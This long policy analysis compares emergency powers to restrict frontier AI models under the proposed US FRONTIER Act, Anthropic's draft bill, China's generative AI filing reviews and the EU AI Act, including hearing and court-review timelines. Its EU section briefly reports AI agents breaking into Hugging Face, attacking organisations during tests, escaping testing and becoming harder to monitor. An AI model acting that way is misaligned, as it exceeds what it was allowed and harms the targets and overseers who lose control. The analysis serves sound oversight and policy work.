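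The available evidence leans slightly towards Anthropic's account. A security researcher who reviewed the findings said that the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 is also specific enough for others to test. But the government may have had evidence that neither the researcher nor Anthropic saw.

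The models may have returned because Anthropic fixed a real danger, or because officials realised that they had overreacted and accepted some commitments as a way out. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, the US and UK governments had reviewed Fable before its release. The US government therefore probably made a mistake, either by missing a serious flaw in that review or by overreacting to a minor one later.

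Anthropic's other dispute with the administration shows how a record lets a judge assess the government's case. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the government had to give the court its administrative record. Judge Rita Lin called it "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). On 27 August she struck down the designation as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Commerce's file on Fable may be much better, since a different department made that decision for different reasons, but no judge has reviewed it.

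Congress could examine the file without making the jailbreak public. The four House members offered to hold a classified meeting and asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard. The government's decision to single out Anthropic would be hard to justify if GPT-5.5 had performed as well on the same code, but would look much more reasonable if only Fable could turn the flaws into a working attack.

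## Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act and rival bills

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, H.R. 9925). The bill would give Commerce an explicit emergency power over frontier models, in place of the export letter it had used in June. Commerce would license private organisations to check the largest developers, but developers would not need a licence to release a model. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

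The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later she had not released the full text. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

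### Licensed verifiers

The bill covers any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years must publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and file a disclosure statement with Commerce. The APA's definition of a licence includes a "registration", so the disclosure statement might technically count as a licence, but the bill gives Commerce no grounds for refusing it.

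Only the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed verifier. The verifier examines the company's safety framework, management and safeguards, including safeguards for models that only its own staff use. The verifier must report regularly and send a supplemental report if new information undermines an earlier conclusion.

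| Step | Routine report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reports to Commerce and the developer | At least every six months | Within 7 days of finding that an earlier conclusion no longer holds |
| Developer tells the verifier what it will correct | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| Verifier says whether that is enough | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer reports to Commerce | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |

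If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but does not have to issue one.

Continuous checking suits AI better than a permit for one version of a model, because the verifier can follow each update. But the verifier cannot stop a release. Under the bill, the developer must describe its corrections but need not make every one the verifier recommends, although Commerce could make some compulsory by rule.

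The verifier also has to apply a difficult standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A laboratory can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but nobody has a reliable way to compare that danger with the value of faster medical research. A verifier that was very optimistic about the benefits could approve a model with a serious risk.

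The bill is meant to discourage lenient verifiers. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. Revocation would be the main penalty because the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

There may also be too few verifiers. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, warns that a shortage could work like a ban and recommends that verifiers publish their waiting times. Under the bill, the GAO would report on the market every year. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first available one. The checks might therefore start 18 months or more after the bill became law, but the Secretary could use section 8 immediately.

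### The calendar for an emergency order

An emergency order can restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, entirely or for particular users or purposes. It usually starts as a provisional order, which takes effect on the day Commerce serves it on the developer. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and rule within 30 days of receiving the request.

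The provisional order ends on day 45 or, if the developer asked for a hearing in time, seven days after the ruling, whichever is sooner. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is in force. He must first make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and must either have ruled on the hearing request or have received no request by the deadline. The table assumes he uses all the time allowed.

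| | Developer applies on day 0 | Developer applies on day 10 | Developer never applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing decision due | Day 30 | Day 40 | None |
| Provisional order lapses | Day 37 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Secretary can issue a final order | Days 30 to 36 | Days 40 to 44 | Days 11 to 44 |
| Final order lapses unless renewed | Day 126 at the latest | Day 134 at the latest | Day 134 at the latest |

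A developer that applies at once can therefore shorten the provisional order by eight days. Waiting gives the developer more time to prepare, but it may not learn much more about the government's case, because the bill guarantees access to the evidence only "in a hearing". Applying on the first day would make sense for most companies.

But the Secretary has little reason to rule on time. If he misses the day 30 deadline, the provisional order continues until day 45 instead of ending on day 37. He cannot issue a final order without a ruling, though, so if he never rules, the developer gets its model back on day 45. Congress could remove the incentive to delay by ending the provisional order seven days after the ruling is due, even if the Secretary has not ruled.

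A developer can get a faster answer by asking the Secretary to rescind the order, which it can do at any time. The Secretary must reply within 14 days, with written reasons. He must lift the order if the developer has met the conditions stated in it or if the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but he does not have to share his evidence when he considers the request.

The Secretary can renew a final order every 90 days without limit, as long as he makes a new finding on current facts each time. The developer can challenge each renewal in court but does not get another hearing, even if the first one took place months earlier and concerned a version of the model that the developer has since repaired. It would be sensible to add a hearing on the second renewal.

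### Notice and the chance to fix the problem

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill does not specify how long the developer gets. The Secretary can skip this step if the risk is too urgent to wait, but must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. The order must describe any correction that could remove the danger.

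Because every provisional order concerns an imminent risk, a Secretary could almost always claim there was no time for notice. A short minimum notice period, such as 24 hours for a hosted model unless an attack is already under way, would make the requirement harder to avoid.

The definition of imminent catastrophic risk is also looser than the term suggests. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of the listed ways, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

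Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the disaster is not close. A model that could help make a biological weapon might qualify as soon as its developer finished training it, even if nobody was trying to misuse it. A court might give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent". Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring evidence that serious harm could occur before an ordinary procedure was complete.

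The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but another AI model does not count as a source. A developer therefore could not rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers. Anthropic made that comparison as part of its defence in June. A developer could still argue that the help was "publicly available", a phrase the bill uses for weapons but does not define.

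The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if Commerce has published methods that apply to the case. This gives Commerce a reason not to publish any methods. A better rule would require an assessment for every final order and let Commerce keep the most sensitive test details confidential.

### What happens at the hearing

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". This requirement would be much better than the verbal evidence that Anthropic described in June, but it would not cover evidence that the Secretary received but disregarded, such as a second laboratory's failure to reproduce an attack. The developer should get that too, since it may be the best evidence against the order.

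The disclosure rule has no exception for classified information. The bill allows a classified annex in reports to Congress but has no procedure for handling classified evidence at a hearing. The Secretary might have to leave out his strongest evidence or face a dispute over secrecy with only 30 days to rule. Congress could let lawyers and engineers with security clearances examine the evidence on the developer's behalf.

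The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and the bill does not define this phrase either. Federal procurement rules use the same standard for temporarily suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts adopted that definition, the Secretary could win without proving that the danger was more likely real than not. That standard might be reasonable for the first few weeks, when a mistaken suspension of a hosted model is easy to reverse, but it is a weak basis for a restriction he can keep renewing.

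The Secretary chooses the hearing officer, who does not have to be an administrative law judge and can come from the team that prepared the order. The Secretary also makes the final decision. He must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. A developer who challenges an order would therefore be asking the Secretary to overturn his own order.

The hearing is probably not a formal hearing under the APA. Section 8 does not require a decision "on the record", and any appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit, which dropped its presumption in favour of formal hearings in 1989. The section's standards of proof and review also suggest an informal procedure. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an agency in a formal hearing must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely right than wrong. "Adequate evidence"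 appears to be a lower standard. The bill also requires courts to use the arbitrary-and-capricious standard and does not mention substantial evidence, the usual test after a formal hearing.

A developer could respond by invoking the Seabrook presumption, since the hearing settles disputed facts about one company. A court might accept this argument after *Loper Bright*, but the wording of section 8 weighs against it.

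If the hearing is informal, the Secretary could conduct it on paper, refuse cross-examination, and talk privately to a rival developer about the evidence. The company might still claim a due process right to question the person who found the flaw, particularly if the order depended on one disputed experiment. A ban on private contacts and a right to question key witnesses would settle both points without turning the hearing into a long trial.

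### Taking a final order to court

Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days and move as quickly as possible, but it has no deadline for a decision. The order stays in force unless the court intervenes.

The judge would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, which still gives the developer far more protection than export law does. The Secretary must make a written finding with facts and reasons, and the judge can compare it with the evidence.

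The bill also makes it harder to suspend an order during the lawsuit. Normally, a judge can do so after finding that the challenger will probably win and would otherwise suffer serious harm. Section 8 applies the same test to a temporary stay as to a final judgment, so the judge may have to find the order unlawful before suspending it. If the case takes more than 90 days, the Secretary may already have replaced the order with a renewal based on new facts.

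A developer that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order faces up to ten years in prison. An order against one model also covers modified versions of that model and, unless the order provides otherwise, later models trained mainly on that model's answers. It could therefore delay several of the developer's future products.

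### Can a lapsed order reach a judge?

Under section 8, no court may review a provisional order "before a final order has been issued". If the Secretary suspends a model on weak evidence and lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final order, the developer can never use the ordinary route to court. An order as short as the 18-day controls on Fable could end before the hearing decision was due.

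Under another provision, if an official restricts a model because of imminent catastrophic risk without following section 8, the restriction is unenforceable and the developer can sue. A developer could argue that this covers an improper provisional order, such as one that skipped notice without good reason. But the ban on reviewing provisional orders has only one stated exception, for constitutional claims, and a court would probably apply the ban because it is more specific.

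A developer could also ignore the order and, if the government sued, argue that the order was invalid. The bill bars this defence against final orders but does not mention provisional ones. Lawyers would almost certainly advise against relying on that omission, because the possible penalties include prison and $10 million a day.

The Secretary can issue another provisional order only if circumstances are "materially different". But a court could not normally check whether the facts had changed, because the new order would also be provisional. A determined Secretary might keep a model offline for months by citing each new version or newly reported flaw.

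Congress would be the main check during this period. The Secretary must send the relevant committees a copy of every order, with the reasons for it, within three days. The committees must also be told within seven days if an order lapses. The public might learn less, since the Secretary has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order, but not provisional orders that lapse.

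Delaying court review has a practical justification, since a judge who paused an order too early might put a dangerous model back online before the Secretary had finished examining it. But that does not justify barring review after the order lapses. Congress could allow suits for a declaration that an order was unlawful and specify that the order's expiry does not end the case. Early review of whether the Secretary had any evidence at all would be better still.

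### How far constitutional claims can go

The exception lets a court hear a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the bill, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue on the first day that Congress may not give the Secretary this power. If a court treated releasing the model as speech, the developer could also point out that section 8 lacks the prompt court review required by *Freedman*.

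It is less clear whether the developer could challenge a particular order. If a Secretary suspended a model because its developer had criticised the president, the developer would be objecting to the Secretary's motive, not to section 8 as a whole, so the government would argue that the exception did not apply.

The company would have a good reply in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, in which the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring constitutional claims without a clear statement from Congress. A judge could use that principle to hear a claim that an order violated the developer's rights. But arguing over jurisdiction would take up part of the order's 45 days, and the government would say that by listing some constitutional claims Congress had deliberately excluded others. The drafters could prevent this argument by adding the words "or an order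 issued under this section".

### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not use another letter like the one to Anthropic for that reason. If it did, the developer could sue, and the department could not rely on an older law unless that law expressly mentioned section 8. This limit would not bind the states.

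Because the clause depends on the official's reason, Commerce could avoid it by saying that it was restricting a model to keep technology from a foreign army or to address a danger too small to count as catastrophic. Officials might then have more freedom to act against a moderate risk than against an extreme one.

The bill covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the developer could still win by proving that officials had hidden their real reason, though that would be hard without access to their documents. A stronger clause would cover any order that takes a frontier model offline for safety or security reasons, with a separate procedure for sanctions and genuine exports.

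The clause would do less about requests such as the one that limited the release of GPT-5.6. A request may have the "effect" of restricting a model, but making the request unenforceable changes nothing if the developer complies voluntarily. Congress could require officials to report such requests to its committees within a few days.

Section 8 is a good design for a short emergency because Commerce could act within hours but would need written reasons and evidence to continue. Its main weakness is that the developer may have no judge to turn to during the first six weeks. That matters more for a small company because, as Amuse on X notes, its investors and engineers may leave before the case is over.

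### Anthropic's draft and the role of judges

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, which relays a Politico report, only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and the Commerce Department would have to ask the judge for an order.

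The most important difference between the draft and the FRONTIER Act is who decides. The draft uses nearly the same threshold for harm, and evaluators on a Commerce registry would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent threat. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on their results.

Under Anthropic's approach, the government would have to go to court before taking a model offline, so someone outside the administration would see the evidence first. This would avoid provisional orders that no court can review, make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked, and fit the prior-restraint cases much better.

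A judge could act quickly. Federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and in urgent cases before hearing from the other side. An order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. But this might not be fast enough if Commerce has to produce a lot of evidence, because a demanding standard of proof could leave a dangerous model online while officials repeated their tests.

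The greater difficulty is that a judge has no staff who can run a model and check whether a jailbreak works, so each side would bring its own experts. The court could appoint a neutral expert, but finding one with the right skills and no ties to a developer might take longer than the emergency allows. Another disadvantage is that a company subject to the law wrote the draft, though an Anthropic spokesperson called its policies "sensible".

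The two approaches could work together. Commerce could suspend a hosted model for 72 hours on its own authority, but would need a judge's permission to extend the suspension. The judge could start with a low standard of proof and require stronger evidence after two weeks. This would let the government act immediately while giving the developer a court hearing within days.

### Mandatory review by the government

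Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs House work on AI, wants a mandatory government review of the most advanced models. According to Amuse on X, which cites the Washington Examiner, he has said third-party audits alone are not enough. OpenAI's lobbyists, by contrast, support provisions of the FRONTIER Act.

A government review could find a problem before release, whereas section 8 depends on someone noticing the problem and calling it imminent. Such a review might also be practical because there are so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different plan, suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. Unlike private assessors, officials would not depend on developers for future contracts.

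Under the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test each model before release but could not block it, and developers could release a model untested if the centre missed its deadline. The plan's weakness is staffing. The institute concluded that the strength of the requirement would depend on the centre's capacity. If several companies finished models in the same month, some of the models might get little real testing.

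Gottheimer's review would amount to licensing only if the government could refuse a model. Otherwise, it would be a compulsory test followed by a public or private warning. If the government had the power to refuse models, Congress would need to decide the questions that section 8 mostly avoids for new models, including how long the review may take and whether a model is approved or refused if the review misses its deadline.

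### Other bills and the next Congress

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, two other House members announced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

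Its best idea is to make developers prepare for a shutdown. An emergency order works best if a company can carry it out precisely, which Anthropic could not do in June. Regular drills could test whether a developer can block one group or one dangerous use while keeping the rest of the service running.

Giving the power to Homeland Security would be harder to combine with the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both bills, the exclusivity clause would probably prevent the department from acting on an imminent catastrophic risk unless the Kill Switch Act referred to section 8. Two departments with separate powers could also give a developer conflicting instructions.

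Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International. Its clearest advantage is support from both parties and from the majority leader. But the Republicans lost the Senate in November, so Thune will soon lose control of the bill's timetable.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Much of the argument was about how far the draft would override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it was harmful overall because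 it would block so many state laws.

The July bill blocks fewer state laws than the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it an improvement that still needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). Trahan's November revision goes further and makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed. This may win over more Democrats, but technology companies would lose the single national standard many of them wanted.

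*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, said in October that he had not ruled out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to keep control of the subject. A select committee could consider Trahan's verifiers and Gottheimer's government review together, while the existing committees might advance competing bills.

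## Registration in China and market restriction in the European Union

Congress is still debating whether the government should review AI models before release. China has required a review since August 2023 for most generative AI services offered to the public. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had passed it, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The European Union does not require approval, but its executive arm, the European Commission, has been able to order a general-purpose model off the market since 2 August 2026.

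### What a Chinese developer files

China's rules are in the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven agencies issued in July 2023. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, explain that Article 17 requires a provider to complete a security assessment and a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot. The Measures do not cover a model that a company only develops or uses internally, so the filing works like a release licence.

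Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement. The provider files its algorithm with the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. The service filing involves much more checking.

The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* lists the steps for companies in the city. A developer gets a form from the provincial office and assesses its own model. It then submits a safety report, its user agreement, its privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without, so officials can see how much the model's behaviour depends on the filters. An agency testing frontier models should also ask for both kinds of account.

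The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it sends the application to the national CAC for a second review. A successful service gets a filing number, which the CAC publishes and the provider must display.

An app that only connects to a model already on file needs a local registration but no safety report. By the end of October, 955 apps and functions had registered this way. A company that fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy must complete the full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*.

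### Test questions and refusal rates

The main test is in a national standard that took effect in November 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The risks include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

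The standard builds on a technical document from February 2024, which gave more detailed numbers. Developers needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 questions from each of the last two sets, the model had to refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

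Testing for needless refusals makes sense, because otherwise a developer could pass by making its model refuse everything difficult. But a 90% pass rate would be far too low for the worst dangers. It would allow 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, and one working recipe for a biological weapon would matter more than the other 99. The list also focuses on what a model writes, not on whether it can break into computers or escape its developer's control.

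CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how far China can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because its developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly. Several of those developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

### How long the review takes

The CAC's notices give totals but no waiting times. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026) estimates that the provincial and national reviews together take three to six months. That is about two to four times as long as a leading model typically stays ahead. The separate algorithm filing takes up to 40 working days, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*. Both figures are rough estimates from companies in the compliance business.

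Apple's AI service for iPhones may be a slower example. According to ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), the service completed its filing on 8 July 2026, under a number containing the digits 20250616. If those digits record the date when officials accepted the application, which is only a guess, the review took almost 13 months. Apple is also not a typical applicant, because it is an American company that needed a Chinese partner's model.

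The CAC is handling more filings. It completed 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Outsiders don't know how many applications are waiting, so they can't tell whether the agency is processing each one faster.

### Is a filing a licence?

Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, an agency is licensing if it examines an application and then permits a particular activity. The agency must normally decide within 20 working days of accepting the application, and can extend this by 10 more. If a lower office reviews the application first, that office has 20 working days of its own.

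A two-stage review could therefore take about 50 working days, or ten weeks. But time spent on testing and expert review does not count toward that total, as long as the agency tells the applicant in writing how long they will take, so a six-month AI review might still comply.

The right to a hearing is also limited. An agency must offer one if a licence directly affects major interests of both the applicant and someone else, such as a neighbour. They have five days to request it, and the agency must hold it within 20 working days. An official who did not review the application presides, both sides can challenge the evidence, and the decision must rest on the hearing record. An agency must also hold a public hearing when other rules require it or when it thinks an important public interest is at stake. A developer applying alone to launch a chatbot might not qualify under any of these rules.

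The law would help a rejected developer more by requiring written reasons and notice of how to appeal. Applying it would also create a serious problem for the CAC, because ministries cannot create new licences through their own rules. They need a law or a decision from the State Council, China's cabinet. The Interim Measures are ministry rules, so if the filing were legally a licence, the agencies might have had no power to create it. The Measures separately require providers to obtain any licence needed under higher law, which suggests that the drafters did not consider the filing to be one.

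Chinese lawyers disagree about the legal status of algorithm filings. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that a filing is an "administrative fact", roughly an official act that does not itself grant or remove rights. This argument makes sense for the original algorithm rules, under which a provider files within ten working days after starting its service. It is much less convincing for a generative AI service, which officials test and can reject. The Guangzhou guide calls the provincial step *shenpi*, an ordinary Chinese term for official approval.

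A 2019 State Council regulation also forbids agencies to disguise licences as filings or registrations, so simply calling the AI procedure a filing should not exempt it from the licensing law. In practice the name seems to have exempted it, since the Guangzhou guide provides for no deadline, hearing or appeal. A national AI law could give the procedure a firmer basis. China's planning agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

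### After a refusal or an update

A developer that fails the provincial review can revise its documents or model in response to the officials' comments and resubmit. If it fails the national review, it must start the filing again. The Guangzhou guide mentions no other remedy.

The developer could still try to sue. In a guiding case published in 2016, China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts to accept a resident's lawsuit over the fire-safety filing for his building, because the filing notice included a judgement on whether the building had passed inspection and didn't just confirm receipt. The same reasoning should apply to an AI filing. But a developer may not want to sue the CAC when it needs the CAC's approval for its next service.

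Updates get less attention than new services. The algorithm rules give a provider ten working days after a change to amend its filing, and the 2025 standard suggests retesting a model after each update. Neither specifies which updates need another full review. In September and October 2026, the CAC reported only one amended filing, although its list already had more than 1,100 services. Most updates therefore appear to go ahead without a new public entry. Apple did amend its filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), but a new type of device is much easier to notice than a new ability.

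This lets Chinese developers improve their models quickly after the first filing, but the test results on file may soon be out of date.

### The European Commission's powers

A developer can release a general-purpose model in the European Union without asking permission. Under the European Commission's guidance, developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must notify the Commission, but they do not have to wait for a reply. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

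The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Act gives the Commission four main powers over general-purpose models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
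| 92 | Evaluate a model, using its own staff or independent experts | The provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and had a chance to respond |

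Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article does not set that condition for ordering a provider to withdraw a model, which is a harsher measure. A court would probably still require strong evidence, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

If a provider offers commitments during formal talks, the Commission can also make them binding and close the matter. Such a deal could resemble the one that brought Fable back, but it would end in a written decision.

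The evaluation power is unusually strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets officials ask for the model's weights, its source code and the same access as the provider's own employees. They can also make the provider switch off logging, so that it cannot learn the tests and train its model to pass them.

### The right to be heard

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, a general law on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Before acting, it must give the provider at least 10 working days to respond.

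If the matter is too urgent to wait for a hearing, the Commission can act first. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This is close to the provisional order in the FRONTIER Act, but without that bill's 45-day limit.

Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing or for questioning witnesses.

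The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted documents, but they are not allowed to share them with the provider. These experts might not know the model well enough to notice a mistake that the provider's own engineers would see at once.

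The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures without first opening formal proceedings, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent violation of the Act. These measures can include stopping a model from reaching the market. In EU competition cases, interim measures must have a fixed duration, but the implementing regulation does not set one.

A provider might argue that the Commission gave itself too much power here. The AI Act let it write rules for evaluations and for the procedure leading to fines, and stopping a release does not clearly fall under either. The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models, but that article does not expressly mention interim measures based on a first impression of the evidence.

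### Review by the EU courts

A provider has two months to challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges give the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the decision. They can also change the amount of a fine.

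The lawsuit does not suspend the measure, but the court's president can suspend it quickly if the provider has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. EU judges rarely treat lost revenue as irreparable unless it threatens a company's survival, so a large developer would struggle to meet this test. A full judgment has recently taken about a year and a half on average.

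### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model providers.

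One set of requests covered safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The AI Office called each request a "simple request for information". The name is misleading because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply.

The Commission's concerns about safety arose from incidents during the summer. While OpenAI was testing two of its models, more than 700 agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. In September the Commission said that it could restrict or recall models and that it was building its own secure test facilities, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

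Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October lawyers were disputing whether the Act applied at all. Some argued that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act would apply once a model escaped from testing and affected the EU market. That position would be easier to defend if the same model was already on sale in Europe, because its provider would already have had duties under the Act. If the model had never been released, the Commission would need a court to accept a much broader reading.

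On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

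In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to use every available measure, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims for itself, which it would need to do before it could defend a recall in court.

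### Who pays for delay

In China, a slow review hurts the developer, which cannot properly launch its service until the review ends, and users, who wait for something that may be safe. The CAC loses little by taking longer, particularly if no deadline applies. But enforcement is imperfect, and many products may reach users without a review. The CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first stage of a 2026 campaign, according to Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the total on the official lists, though some of the products may have broken other rules.

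In Europe, the developer can keep selling its model while the Commission investigates, and the public bears the risk if the model is dangerous. At least 14 weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July and the Commission's specific questions in November.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Two reviews and a filing number | No approval |
| While officials decide | Service should stay closed to the public | Model normally stays available |
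| Right to respond | Resubmission; no hearing in the Guangzhou guide | 10 working days before most measures, 21 days before a fine |
| Urgent restriction | Rarely needed before launch, since the service is not yet public | Immediate, with a chance to respond afterwards |
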